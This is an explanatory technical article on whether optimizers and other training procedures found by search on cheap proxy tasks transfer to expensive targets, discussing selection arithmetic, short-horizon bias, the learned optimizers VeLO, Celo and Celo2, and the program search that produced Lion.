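# When optimizers discovered on toy proxy tasks generalize to real targets

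## Searching on cheap tasks for methods meant for expensive ones

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the network does its task well. Researchers design most methods for this by hand, but they can also have a program generate many candidate methods, try each one on some task, and keep whichever scores best. Here, a *procedure* is anything reusable that such a search discovers: an optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights), a learning rule, an architecture, a heuristic or a training method. The *search space* is the set of procedures that a search can express.

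The tasks are nearly always small because large ones are expensive. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report of a language model, puts pretraining (the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict text) at about 235,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, at roughly €2 an hour. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes an image classifier that trains in 3.29 seconds on one A100. A thousand runs of the classifier take 55 minutes and cost less than €2, and the language model's pretraining budget would cover about 257 million runs.

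Training a frontier language model costs too much for anyone to try a thousand optimizers on one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models, out of about $5 billion on research computing. Part of the rest went to experiments at various scales. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold a year.

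### The two loops

Suppose a team wants an optimizer for a large language model and chooses it by testing candidates on a tiny image classifier. The classifier learns from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square and labelled with one of ten classes. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for checking the result. Training the classifier once, with one optimizer, is an *inner loop*. The *outer loop* is the search, in which the team compares the accuracies from many inner loops, drops the poor optimizers, varies the good ones and runs again. The classifier is the *proxy task* and the language model is the *target task*. The team may also set aside a *held-out task*, such as training a small language model, which it doesn't use until the search is over.

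Although no single classifier trains on the 10,000 checking pictures, they are not a held-out task, because the outer loop uses every candidate's accuracy on them. After a thousand candidates, the winner owes its place partly to those particular pictures. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, criticize several well-known benchmarks for AI research agents because they test an algorithm on the dataset for which the agent developed it. Their own benchmark hides the final datasets from the agent. On the datasets that the agents knew, the best of three language models earned an Elo rating (the chess system for ranking players from their games) of 1031, against 1129 for standard human-written code. On the hidden datasets, the model dropped to 998 and the human code rose to 1144. The gap therefore grew from 98 points to 146,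 a small change but consistent with the agent's algorithms being partly fitted to the datasets it knew.

### What an optimizer does

Training needs a *loss*, a number that is high when the network does badly. At each step the computer takes a small random batch of data and works out the *gradient* $g_t$: for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction,

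$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t,$$

where the *learning rate* $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Most users add *momentum*, a running sum of past steps that fades by a factor $\beta$ each time:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + \eta\, g_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - m_t.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient that keeps pointing the same way builds up to steps ten times as long, while gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel.

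AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced as a repair of the older optimizer Adam, is the usual choice for language models. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1},$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},$$

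$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta \left( \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\, w_{t-1} \right).$$

The middle line corrects for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the first step, $\hat m_1$ equals the gradient and $\hat v_1$ equals its square, so the fraction is plus or minus one and every weight moves by about $\eta$, regardless of its gradient's size. This partly holds at later steps, because AdamW scales each weight's step separately, whereas SGD multiplies all gradients by the same $\eta$. The last term is *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

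People have to choose $\eta$, $\lambda$ and the $\beta$s, which are called *hyperparameters*, before training starts. The meaning of $\lambda$ depends on the implementation. The equation above follows the popular software library PyTorch. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes that PyTorch multiplies the decay by the learning rate, which Loshchilov and Hutter's original version doesn't do. At a learning rate of 0.001, the same $\lambda$ therefore shrinks the weights a thousand times less in PyTorch than in the original.

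### How a target differs from a proxy

Model size, the most obvious difference between cheap and expensive tasks, need not matter much. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small and large models mostly respond similarly to changes in training data, even when their compute differs by a factor of 175, although predictions from much smaller proxies sometimes failed. The effect of changing the optimizer seems to depend more on model size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers with AdamW. They measured speedup as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. The best optimizers had a speedup of 1.4 on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only about 1.1 on models with 1.2 billion.

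The *horizon*, the number of training steps a candidate runs before it is scored, can change how candidates rank. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a controlled comparison of eleven methods, some optimizers beat AdamW only at certain training durations. The best hyperparameters can also change with the horizon. Loshchilov and Hutter found that longer runs work best with smaller weight decay, so a value tuned on a three-second run will probably be too strong for a three-week one.

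Goldie and colleagues report that the ranking of discovered algorithms also changes between datasets within a single kind of problem. Moving to a new domain, such as from images to text, is a larger change of the same sort. The running example has a real precedent in SGD and Adam. According to Loshchilov and Hutter, SGD with momentum still gave the best results on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and Adam usually did worse on images. A team that compared the two on CIFAR-10 would have chosen SGD to train language models, where Adam's descendant became standard.

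Finally, the proxy may measure a different quantity, such as classification accuracy when the team cares about how well the language model answers questions. This can be deliberate. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 different text collections to test whether small models could predict which collection would be best for large ones. Small models often score near chance on multiple-choice tests, so their accuracy carries little information. The probability they assign to the right answer starts to change at a smaller scale, and it predicted the large models' accuracy at least as well as the small models' accuracy did.

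### What selection on a proxy buys

How much of a gain on the proxy should survive on the target? A simple model gives a number. Let every candidate have a proxy score $P$ and a target score $T$, each rescaled so that the average candidate gets 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Suppose that the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$. Then

$$T = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\; Z,$$

where $Z$ is another standard normal variable, independent of $P$. It stands for everything about performance on the target that the proxy misses.

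Now run $N$ candidates and keep the one with the highest $P$. Its expected proxy score is $m(N)$, the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. Choosing by $P$ does nothing to $Z$, which still averages zero, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{winner}}] = r \, m(N).$$

There is no neat formula for $m(N)$, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* collects good approximations and exact values for small $N$. In standard deviations, the gains are:

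| Candidates tried | Gain on the proxy | Gain on the target, r = 0.8 | Gain on the target, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 1.46 |

Testing ten candidates on the good proxy gives a better result, on average, than testing a thousand on the poor one. Matching that result with the poor proxy would take roughly 30,000 candidates. With $r = 0.3$ and a thousand candidates, the winner is worse on the target than the average candidate about one time in six. Plant and animal breeders have long used the same arithmetic. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2023) give the response to selection as intensity times accuracy times spread, where accuracy is the correlation between what the breeder can measure and what the breeder wants to pass on.

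A correlation of 0.8 is attainable when the proxy and target are similar. In Magnusson and colleagues' experiments, results from models with 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two text collections was better for a model with one billion about 80% of the time, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.8 if the scores are jointly normal. Those two tasks differed mainly in scale. Training on small images differs much more from training a large language model, so a correlation of 0.8 would be surprising there.

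The correlation also depends on the proxy's learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, ranked 23 text collections with small models and compared the result with the ranking from larger, individually tuned models. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used rates below 0.0001. The researchers explain this by splitting the loss change from one training step into a slope term proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ and a curvature term proportional to $\eta^2$. The slope term orders the datasets in much the same way in small and large models, but at standard learning rates the curvature term is large enough to scramble that order.

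### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula uses one $r$ for all candidates, but only the correlation among the good ones matters for the search. If half the optimizers in a search space are broken, so that the loss explodes on any task, they do badly on both proxy and target while the working half does better on both, and the overall correlation is high. But among the working optimizers, the ranking on the classifier could still be unrelated to the ranking on the language model, in which case the formula predicts a gain that the search won't deliver.

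The correlation between proxy and target weakens somewhat among the top candidates even when the model holds exactly. If $r$ is 0.8 over all candidates, it is about 0.48 within the best tenth on the proxy, because those candidates differ little in $P$ but still vary just as much in $Z$. The expected gain already allows for this, but the finalists' order on the proxy is a weak guide to their order on the target. This is consistent with Magnusson and colleagues' finding that small runs led to better decisions on tests where scores were widely spread and varied little between runs. Finalists have similar scores because they were all selected for scoring high. Repeating their runs with new random seeds removes some of the luck, but none of the systematic difference between a classifier and a language model.

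The shrinkage from 3.24 to $r$ times 3.24 is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people select for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind *regressional*, because it comes from an imperfect correlation, and distinguishes it from an *extremal* kind, in which strong selection picks candidates outside the range where the correlation held. The extremal kind is worse. An optimizer might take steps so large that training would collapse after ten thousand updates, yet score best on a proxy task that ends after a few hundred. In a cruder case, some of the agents that Goldie and colleagues tested hard-coded the array dimensions of the known datasets, so their code failed on anything else.

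In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers optimized language models against a learned score while tracking a second, "gold" score that represented the real aim. If the learned score had been the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would have kept rising, only more slowly. Instead it rose and then fell, so either the noise had a different distribution or the optimization was exploiting flaws in the learned score. The equivalent in a search over procedures is *meta-overfitting*, where proxy scores keep rising while scores on larger or different tasks fall. This was measured in the search that produced the Lion optimizer.

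A high correlation between proxy and goal is therefore only weak evidence that the candidate with the best proxy score will do well on the real target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats correlation as a first check, then considers how the expected value of the goal changes among candidates above a proxy-score threshold as that threshold rises. A team can estimate this by testing a few candidates from several levels of the proxy ranking at a larger scale.

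### What counts as transfer

In the arithmetic above, zero is the performance of the average candidate. AdamW is much better than average, so an optimizer can gain a full standard deviation on the target and still lose to it. A procedure *transfers* if its advantage over a well-tuned baseline on the proxy tasks persists on the target task, provided the baseline has been tuned on the target as much as the procedure has.

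The measured speedup of a new optimizer depends heavily on how well the AdamW baseline is tuned. Wen and colleagues took the AdamW settings that many papers on new optimizers had borrowed from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and retuned only the learning rate for a model of 100 million weights. This alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Many of those papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. When Wen and colleagues thoroughly tuned every optimizer, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the remaining advantage no longer improved results on standard tests.

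Giving every optimizer identical settings favours whichever one the settings happen to suit. The best weight decay, for instance, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Equal effort means a separate search for each optimizer, but the target takes too much compute for that. Wen and colleagues tuned in full on models of up to half a billion weights, fitted curves to the best settings, and used the curves to predict settings for 1.2 billion. They had enough compute for only one complete check at that size, for AdamW, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. For the largest models, then, the baseline's settings are usually extrapolated from small runs too.

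## VeLO and Celo2: neural-network optimizers trained on small tasks

A *learned optimizer* replaces a hand-written update formula, such as SGD or AdamW, with a small neural network. The network takes in statistics about each weight, such as its recent gradients, and outputs the change to make to that weight. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) used an LSTM, a kind of network with a memory that carries over from one step to the next. It beat hand-designed optimizers on its training tasks and also worked well on new tasks with similar structure. Since then, the main difficulty has been getting learned optimizers to work on dissimilar tasks.

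Google researchers trained VeLO on thousands of tasks in 2022, using an enormous amount of compute, but it did poorly on large language models. Celo2, from February 2026, was trained on only four tiny image tasks, in 4.5 GPU-hours, yet it successfully trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model.

### From gradients to an update

VeLO and Celo2 share a core design, which *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes step by step. For every weight, the optimizer keeps three running averages of the gradient, with $\beta$ set to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and one of the squared gradient. AdamW keeps one of each. The first gradient average mostly reflects the last ten steps, and the third mostly reflects the last thousand. For every weight matrix, the optimizer also averages the squared gradients along each row and each column, which takes far less memory than storing another number per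 weight.

The inputs to the network, called *features*, are the weight itself, its gradient, the running averages, and copies of the gradient and its averages rescaled by the row and column statistics. The optimizer divides each feature by its root mean square over the whole matrix, so that the inputs have similar sizes whether the matrix belongs to a tiny model or a huge one. In the standard version the network has two hidden layers of four units and fewer than 200 weights of its own. Its two outputs are a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, which give the update

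$$\Delta w = \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \Delta w,$$

with both $\lambda$s fixed at 0.001. The same little network runs separately for every weight, so an optimizer that learned on a model with 2,000 weights can at least run on a model with a billion.

### Training the optimizer

Let $\phi$ stand for the optimizer's own weights and $J(\phi)$ for the average loss during an inner loop that uses it. The outer loop has to lower $J$. It could compute the gradient of $J$ by working backwards through every step of the inner loop, but over hundreds of steps the errors pile up and the answer becomes very noisy. VeLO and Celo2 use *evolution strategies* instead, which need only the score of each run. The outer loop makes $n$ copies of the optimizer, adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the weights of each, trains a model with every copy, and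 records the average loss $J_i$ of each run. Its estimate of the gradient is the noise weighted by the losses:

$$\frac{J_1 \epsilon_1 + J_2 \epsilon_2 + \dots + J_n \epsilon_n}{n\sigma^2}.$$

If copies with a larger value for some weight tend to produce higher losses, the outer loop lowers that weight. It then draws new noise and repeats the process.

This requires $n$ whole training runs for one small change to $\phi$. A variant called persistent evolution strategies, which Celo2 uses, cuts each run into segments of 50 steps and changes $\phi$ after every segment while the inner model continues training. Noise from an early segment can still raise the loss hundreds of steps later, so the method keeps its estimate unbiased by weighting each segment's loss by the sum of all the noise the run has received so far.

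### Why short runs favour small steps

However good the estimate, it measures performance over the horizon of the inner loop, and inner loops are short. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed with a simple model why this matters. The loss is a bowl, steep in some directions and flat in others. Each gradient is correct about the curvature $h$ but slightly wrong about where the bottom lies, as if the bottom jumped around with variance $\sigma^2$. If $\theta$ is the distance from the true bottom in one direction, an SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

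$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{t+1}^2] = (1-\eta h)^2\, \mathbb{E}[\theta_t^2] + \eta^2 h^2 \sigma^2.$$

The first term is progress towards the bottom and the second is jitter from the noise. A flat direction needs a large $\eta$ to make progress, but a large $\eta$ creates a lot of jitter in the steep directions.

Suppose there are just two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.01, and each starts with an excess loss of 1. Following Wu and colleagues, let the noise variance be $1/h$. The total excess loss is then:

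| Training | η = 0.1 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 200 steps | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 200 steps, then 20 more at η = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

A search that scores candidates after 20 steps picks the small learning rate. At the large rate, jitter in the steep direction adds 0.5 to the loss and hides the faster progress in the flat direction. Lowering the rate at the end removes nearly all the jitter and leaves the large rate ahead by a factor of about twelve.

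The effect occurs only with both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues proved that when curvature is equal in all directions, the best learning rate for the next step is also best in the long run. Earlier work had shown the same for noiseless, bowl-shaped losses if momentum is chosen along with the rate. Neural networks have plenty of both noise and uneven curvature. According to University of Toronto lecture slides, one of the team's experiments fitted a three-number learning-rate schedule on handwritten digits and scored it after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. In the paper's experiments, horizons of 100 steps, typical of work at the time, led to learning rates that were orders of magnitude too small. Schedules fitted over 100 or 1,000 steps did far worse than a fixed rate tuned by hand.

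### VeLO: thousands of tasks

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to fix this by training the optimizer on longer runs and more tasks, at a scale nobody had attempted before. They generated tasks by randomly combining model types, datasets, loss functions, layer sizes and activation functions. The models included image classifiers, language models and even other learned optimizers. They also altered the tasks for variety, for instance by rescaling the weights. They ran every inner loop to completion and scored it on its final training loss, starting with short runs on small models and moving to longer runs on larger ones. Most runs had at most 20,000 steps, but those in the last phase had up to 200,000. Training took about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks), which Moudgil and colleagues put at roughly ten times the compute for GPT-3.

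VeLO also learns much more than the core design above does. A 512-unit LSTM tracks each weight matrix and generates the weights of the small network that updates that matrix. The LSTM's inputs include the current loss and the fraction of training completed, so VeLO can set its own learning-rate schedule. The user supplies only the planned number of steps.

In the original evaluation, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks. To reach the same loss as VeLO, Adam would have to run more than four times as long on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times as long on 14% of them. VeLO also beat the best of a thousand configurations of NAdamW, a relative of AdamW, on over 85% of the tasks. But the test tasks resembled the training tasks, and each took less than an hour on a single chip.

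In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested VeLO on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark: image classification, reconstructing medical scans, predicting clicks on advertisements, and predicting properties of molecules. They compared it with five standard optimizers at default settings. Each optimizer had a limited time to reach one target on the training data and another target on the validation data (data held back to check the model). Adam reached all four training targets. VeLO reached only the one for the molecule task, taking 13,215 seconds compared with Adam's 9,277. Since the researchers hadn't tuned Adam for these tasks, this is strong evidence against a general fourfold speedup.

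VeLO did better on validation data, where it reached three targets in time and Adam reached only one. VeLO scored 0.71 on the benchmark's combined measure of time to the validation targets, while the best hand-designed optimizer scored 0.49. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several of these models overfit, so an optimizer that minimizes the training loss less thoroughly can do better on validation data. This may well be right, but the result would still be useful to someone who cares about validation performance.

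They also disputed the claim that VeLO has nothing to tune. When they set VeLO's planned number of steps to 75% of the true number, it reached the training target for advertisements, which it had missed with the full number, but then missed the target for molecules. The planned number of steps is therefore a hyperparameter whose best value varies by task.

Metz and colleagues themselves reported where VeLO performs poorly. It fell behind tuned baselines on models above roughly 500 million weights (Moudgil and colleagues give the limit as 600 million). An image model with 650 million weights trained noticeably worse with VeLO than with Adam. Training an eight-billion-weight language model with VeLO was unstable, and the model did worse at each step than with an untuned standard optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step. Even at 100 million weights, many language-model runs diverged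 until the team added weight decay by hand. Long runs were also a problem. On one materials-science task, VeLO was far ahead of the baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 or more it gave worse results than in shorter runs.

These limits roughly match VeLO's training tasks, which varied in architecture and data but were nearly all small. Few had even 25 million weights, because the team sampled fast tasks more often to save compute.

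### Celo: learning less on four tasks

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, took the opposite approach and fixed the training set at four tasks. Each task trains a classifier with one hidden layer of 32 units, or about 2,400 weights, on images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The images come from CIFAR-10 and three other collections, of handwritten digits, clothes and house numbers. The team split the optimizer into an update rule, which is a small network like the one above, and a scheduler, which is an LSTM that outputs a single multiplier for all updates. They trained the rule first, froze it, and then trained the scheduler.

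Their test used 17 of VeLO's 83 tasks. The score is the final loss of the best tuned Adam run divided by the final loss of the optimizer, averaged over the middle half of the results, so anything above 1 beats Adam. All but the full VeLO had 24 GPU-hours of training on the four small tasks:

| Optimizer | Score |
|---|---|
| VeLO's design, four tasks | 0.96 |
| Celo, rule and scheduler trained together | 0.89 |
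| Celo, rule and scheduler trained in turn | 1.20 |
| Full VeLO, 4,000 TPU-months | 1.41 |

VeLO's design was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was trained without the *task augmentation* that Celo used. Task augmentation multiplies all of the inner model's weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. This changes the gradients but not the model's initial outputs, so four tasks behave like many. Augmentation raised a reduced version of VeLO from 0.90 to about 1.0, still well below Celo. Moudgil and colleagues attribute the 0.89 for joint training to overfitting on the four tasks.

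Full VeLO still won by a clear margin, though the 17 tasks resemble its training tasks and were new to Celo. Celo was unstable on the much larger MLCommons tasks. When the team combined Celo's scheduler with Adam's update rule, the models trained, but their final validation results were worse than those of well-tuned baselines. This suggests that Celo's learned update rule caused the instability. In the later paper, Moudgil and colleagues instead blame the learned scheduler. Celo2 removed the scheduler and also changed the update rule, so its success doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

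### Celo2, line by line

At each training step, Celo2 does the following:

1. It updates the running averages with the new gradients.
2. It starts an empty list for the new weights, then handles every weight matrix in parallel.
3. For each matrix, it computes the features described above, leaving out the ones that track training progress.
4. The small network, now with eight units per hidden layer, turns the features into one number per weight. There is no separate magnitude.
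5. A fixed procedure *orthogonalizes* the resulting matrix, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction. This comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer.
6. Celo2 divides the update by its root mean square.
7. It multiplies the update by the learning rate and subtracts it, together with the weight decay: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\Delta w - \eta\lambda w$.

Line 6 makes a typical weight move by about $\eta$ at every step, so the small network can shape the update within a matrix but can't change its overall size. The user picks $\eta$ and its schedule, which in the language-model tests was a short warm-up followed by a gradual decay to zero. The full version also uses AdamW for parameters that aren't matrices, such as biases, and in the language models for the embeddings (the numbers that represent each word or word fragment).

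| Part of the update | VeLO | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern within a matrix | learned | learned, then orthogonalized |
| Size for each matrix | learned | fixed by normalization |
| Learning rate | learned | chosen by the user |
| Schedule over the run | learned | standard, set by hand |
| Biases and embeddings | learned | AdamW |

Celo2's training runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, and its score was the average loss over the run, which rewards early progress. According to Wu and colleagues, such a set-up should produce steps that are far too small. This short-horizon bias probably did so little harm because Celo2's network doesn't control the overall step size, so the outer loop can't train it to make the steps too small.

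### Results on large tasks

The largest test was training a language model with GPT-3's architecture and 1.3 billion weights, about 540,000 times as many as in the tasks Celo2 was trained on. Celo2 trained it stably and reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW, while VeLO failed on the same model. The run used ten tokens (words or word fragments) of text per weight instead of the usual twenty.

To test long runs, the team trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in Celo2's training. Celo2 beat AdamW and reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps, even though VeLO had trained on ImageNet pictures and on this type of model. In three Atari games, where the model learns by trial and error from the score, Celo2 roughly matched AdamW, while VeLO got stuck at a much lower score.

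### What the ablations show

The team also removed or changed one ingredient at a time (an *ablation*), retrained the optimizer, and used it on a language model with 30 million weights, tuning the learning rate in each case. They did this with a simpler version of Celo2, without orthogonalization or AdamW. Lower loss is better:

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Complete recipe | 3.812 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |
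| Four hidden units per layer | 4.128 |
| 32 hidden units per layer | 3.869 |
| No output normalization | 3.961 |
| Normalization only when used, not in training | 3.992 |
| A cap on the update's size instead of normalization | 4.084 |
| Network also outputs a magnitude | 3.900 |
| Squared-gradient average with β = 0.999, not 0.95 | 3.893 |

Task augmentation matters most. Output normalization improves results by 0.15 if the optimizer trains with it, but makes them slightly worse if added after training. It therefore does more than keep large runs from diverging, because the network has to learn a rule that suits the restriction. Results also get worse if the network has a magnitude output, even with normalization, or more than eight units per layer.

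The ablations also show that a language model helped shape Celo2. The small network's weights were learned only from 8-by-8 images, but people chose the number of hidden units, the value of $\beta$ and the form of normalization by comparing losses on the 30-million-weight language model. That model was therefore not a held-out task by the definition in the previous section. The larger language models are better evidence, though they differ from it mainly in size. The ImageNet and Atari tests differ more from the tasks that guided the design.

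### Was the comparison fair?

VeLO ran once on each task, at its default settings. For the language models, Celo2 was tuned over seven learning rates and three values of weight decay. Its best learning rate fell by a factor of 23, from 0.000464 at 30 million weights to 0.00002 at 1.3 billion, so the small model's setting would have been far off for the large one. Celo2's update rule transfers, but users still have to search for the learning rate.

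A fair comparison would give VeLO the same number of tries, with different step counts and some weight decay, both of which are known to help it on some tasks. VeLO would probably still lose on the largest models, because training was unstable at eight billion weights in its original tests, even with weight decay. But the published gap overstates the difference between the two rules.

AdamW is the more important baseline, and its learning rate and weight decay were tuned at least as much as Celo2's. On the smallest language model, its learning rate was chosen from 13 candidates. The comparison may still understate AdamW, for two reasons. First, the language-model runs fixed AdamW's $\beta_2$ at 0.999 but set the corresponding constant in Celo2 to 0.95. Moudgil and colleagues call 0.95 standard for language models and chose it because it lowered Celo2's loss. Second, AdamW's best learning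 rate in all three Atari games was 0.001, the highest in the sweep, so a higher one might have done better. Celo2 only matched AdamW in those games, so a slightly stronger AdamW would have beaten it. Orthogonalization also makes Celo2 about 1.3 times as slow as Adam, which comparisons by number of steps don't account for.

The comparison with Muon is the most informative because it isolates the learned part. One variant of Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the output of the small network instead of ordinary momentum. On a language model with 124 million weights, this variant finished at a loss of 3.35588 and Muon at 3.35636. The learned rule was ahead for most of the run, but the final difference of 0.0005 is tiny compared with the effects in the ablation table. On this task, a hand-written momentum formula works practically as well as the network trained on 8-by-8 images.

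### From 160 steps to 100,000

Choi, Maulana and Jung (October 2026) tested an even larger increase in run length. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, they trained an optimizer for 0.87 GPU-hours on four models with fewer than 10,000 weights each, in runs of 160 steps. They then used it to train BERT-Tiny, a small language model that fills in missing words, for 100,000 steps.

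Their optimizer stores averages $S_1, \dots, S_H$ of past gradients, each covering a different stretch of time. For every group of up to 256 weights, its network only decides how to mix them:

$$\Delta\theta = -s \sum_{h} a_h S_h, \qquad a_h \ge 0, \quad \sum_h a_h = 1, \quad 0 < s < 2.$$

Every update is therefore a weighted average of gradients already computed during training, multiplied by a limited factor, whereas a VeLO update can be an arbitrary function of the features.

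On BERT-Tiny, the learned optimizer reached a final validation loss of 3.463, against 3.810 for Adam. On a small GPT-style model, it reached 4.250 against 4.268 after 50,000 steps. But Adam updated the embeddings and the output layer in these runs. When the learned optimizer updated everything, it lost on both models, with 3.889 against 3.815 and 4.299 against 4.268. It also lost narrowly on BERT-Tiny when its memory covered only the last 63 steps, as in training, so its win there depended on people choosing to extend the memory to the whole run. Choi and colleagues kept Adam's learning rate at 0.001 throughout because they wanted to compare optimizers out of the box, so the experiment doesn't test transfer against a well-tuned baseline. Both language models are also very small, with two layers each. The experiment is good evidence that a restricted rule can stay stable for 625 times its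 training horizon, but weak evidence that it beats Adam.

### Breadth or restriction?

VeLO was trained on far more tasks than Celo2 and had far more freedom in what it could learn. Which of these differences explains why Celo2 worked on large models and VeLO didn't?

Training on more tasks clearly helps near the training distribution. Full VeLO scored 1.41 on the 17 small tasks, while the same design trained on only four tasks scored 0.96. But the benefit didn't extend to models much larger than those in training, and training on models that large would have taken too much compute. With the same four tasks and the same compute, the more restricted Celo scored 1.20, compared with 0.96 for VeLO's design.

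A restriction, in the previous section's sense, removes candidates from the search space that do well on the proxy and badly on the target. Normalization, for example, rules out an optimizer that does well after a few hundred updates only because it shrinks its steps. Task augmentation addresses the same weakness by broadening the training tasks, with little extra compute. It varies the scale of the weights and gradients, which is one of the things that change between a tiny model and a large one. However, VeLO was also trained with augmentation, so augmentation can't explain the difference between VeLO and Celo2.

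Training a modern design on small tasks isn't enough by itself. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) also trained its optimizers on four tiny image tasks, using a method meant for long runs, but these optimizers generalized less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. The paper suggests larger-scale training and scaling rules such as μP, which adjusts a model's initial weights and step sizes to its width so that settings for a narrow model still suit a wide one. μLO (2024), a learned optimizer, already uses μP, so here too people supply the part that has to work across sizes and the search finds the rest. Moudgil and colleagues describe μLO as generalizing to wider and deeper models and to longer runs of a task it trained on.

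Restriction therefore looks like the better explanation for Celo2's success at scale, but the evidence is incomplete because Celo2 differs from VeLO in several ways at once: its normalization, its orthogonalization, its use of AdamW for some parameters and its reliance on the user for a learning rate. The ablations separate some of these at 30 million weights, well below the size at which VeLO began to fall behind. A cleaner test would train Celo2's restricted rule on VeLO's thousands of tasks. If training on a broader set of tasks still helps when people set the step size, that optimizer should beat Muon by much more than 0.0005.

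## Lion: an optimizer found by program search

VeLO and Celo2 are small neural networks, so their rules are hard to read or edit. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, instead searched over short programs, which people can read, shorten and test part by part. Their search at Google produced Lion, whose name comes from "evolved sign momentum". Lion can be written in three lines of algebra and stores one number per weight, where AdamW stores two. In the original tests, it clearly beat AdamW on many image tasks. In later comparisons with more even tuning, nearly all on language or diffusion models, it mostly matched AdamW or did worse.

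### The search

Each candidate is a function that runs once per training step. It takes the weights `w`, the gradient `g`, the schedule's current learning rate `lr`, and two stored arrays, `m` and `v`. It returns the change to the weights and the new contents of `m` and `v`. AdamW fits this form, with its two running averages in `m` and `v`, so no program in the search space needs more memory than AdamW.

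The body of the function is a list of assignments of any length. Each applies one of 45 mathematical functions (an appendix lists 43) to variables or constants. Most are standard operations such as square roots and sines, but a few are shorthand for common steps in optimizers. The most important is

$$\text{interp}(x, y, a) = (1-a)\,x + a\,y,$$

which updates a running average in a single statement.

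Good programs are very rare in this space. Chen and colleagues tried more than 2 million random programs on a cheap task, and the best was still much worse than AdamW. So they used evolution, starting from 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each cycle, the computer draws two programs at random, copies the better one and mutates the copy by inserting a statement, deleting one or changing one argument. The copy then replaces the oldest program in the population. Evolution beat both random search and a search that could change only AdamW's constants, although each of those had four times the compute.

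Before running a program, the computer traces how the program's outputs depend on its inputs. This catches many invalid programs and shows when a new program does the same computation as an earlier one, so the computer can reuse the earlier score. By the end of a search, about 89% of new programs were such repeats, and reusing scores cut the computation needed roughly tenfold.

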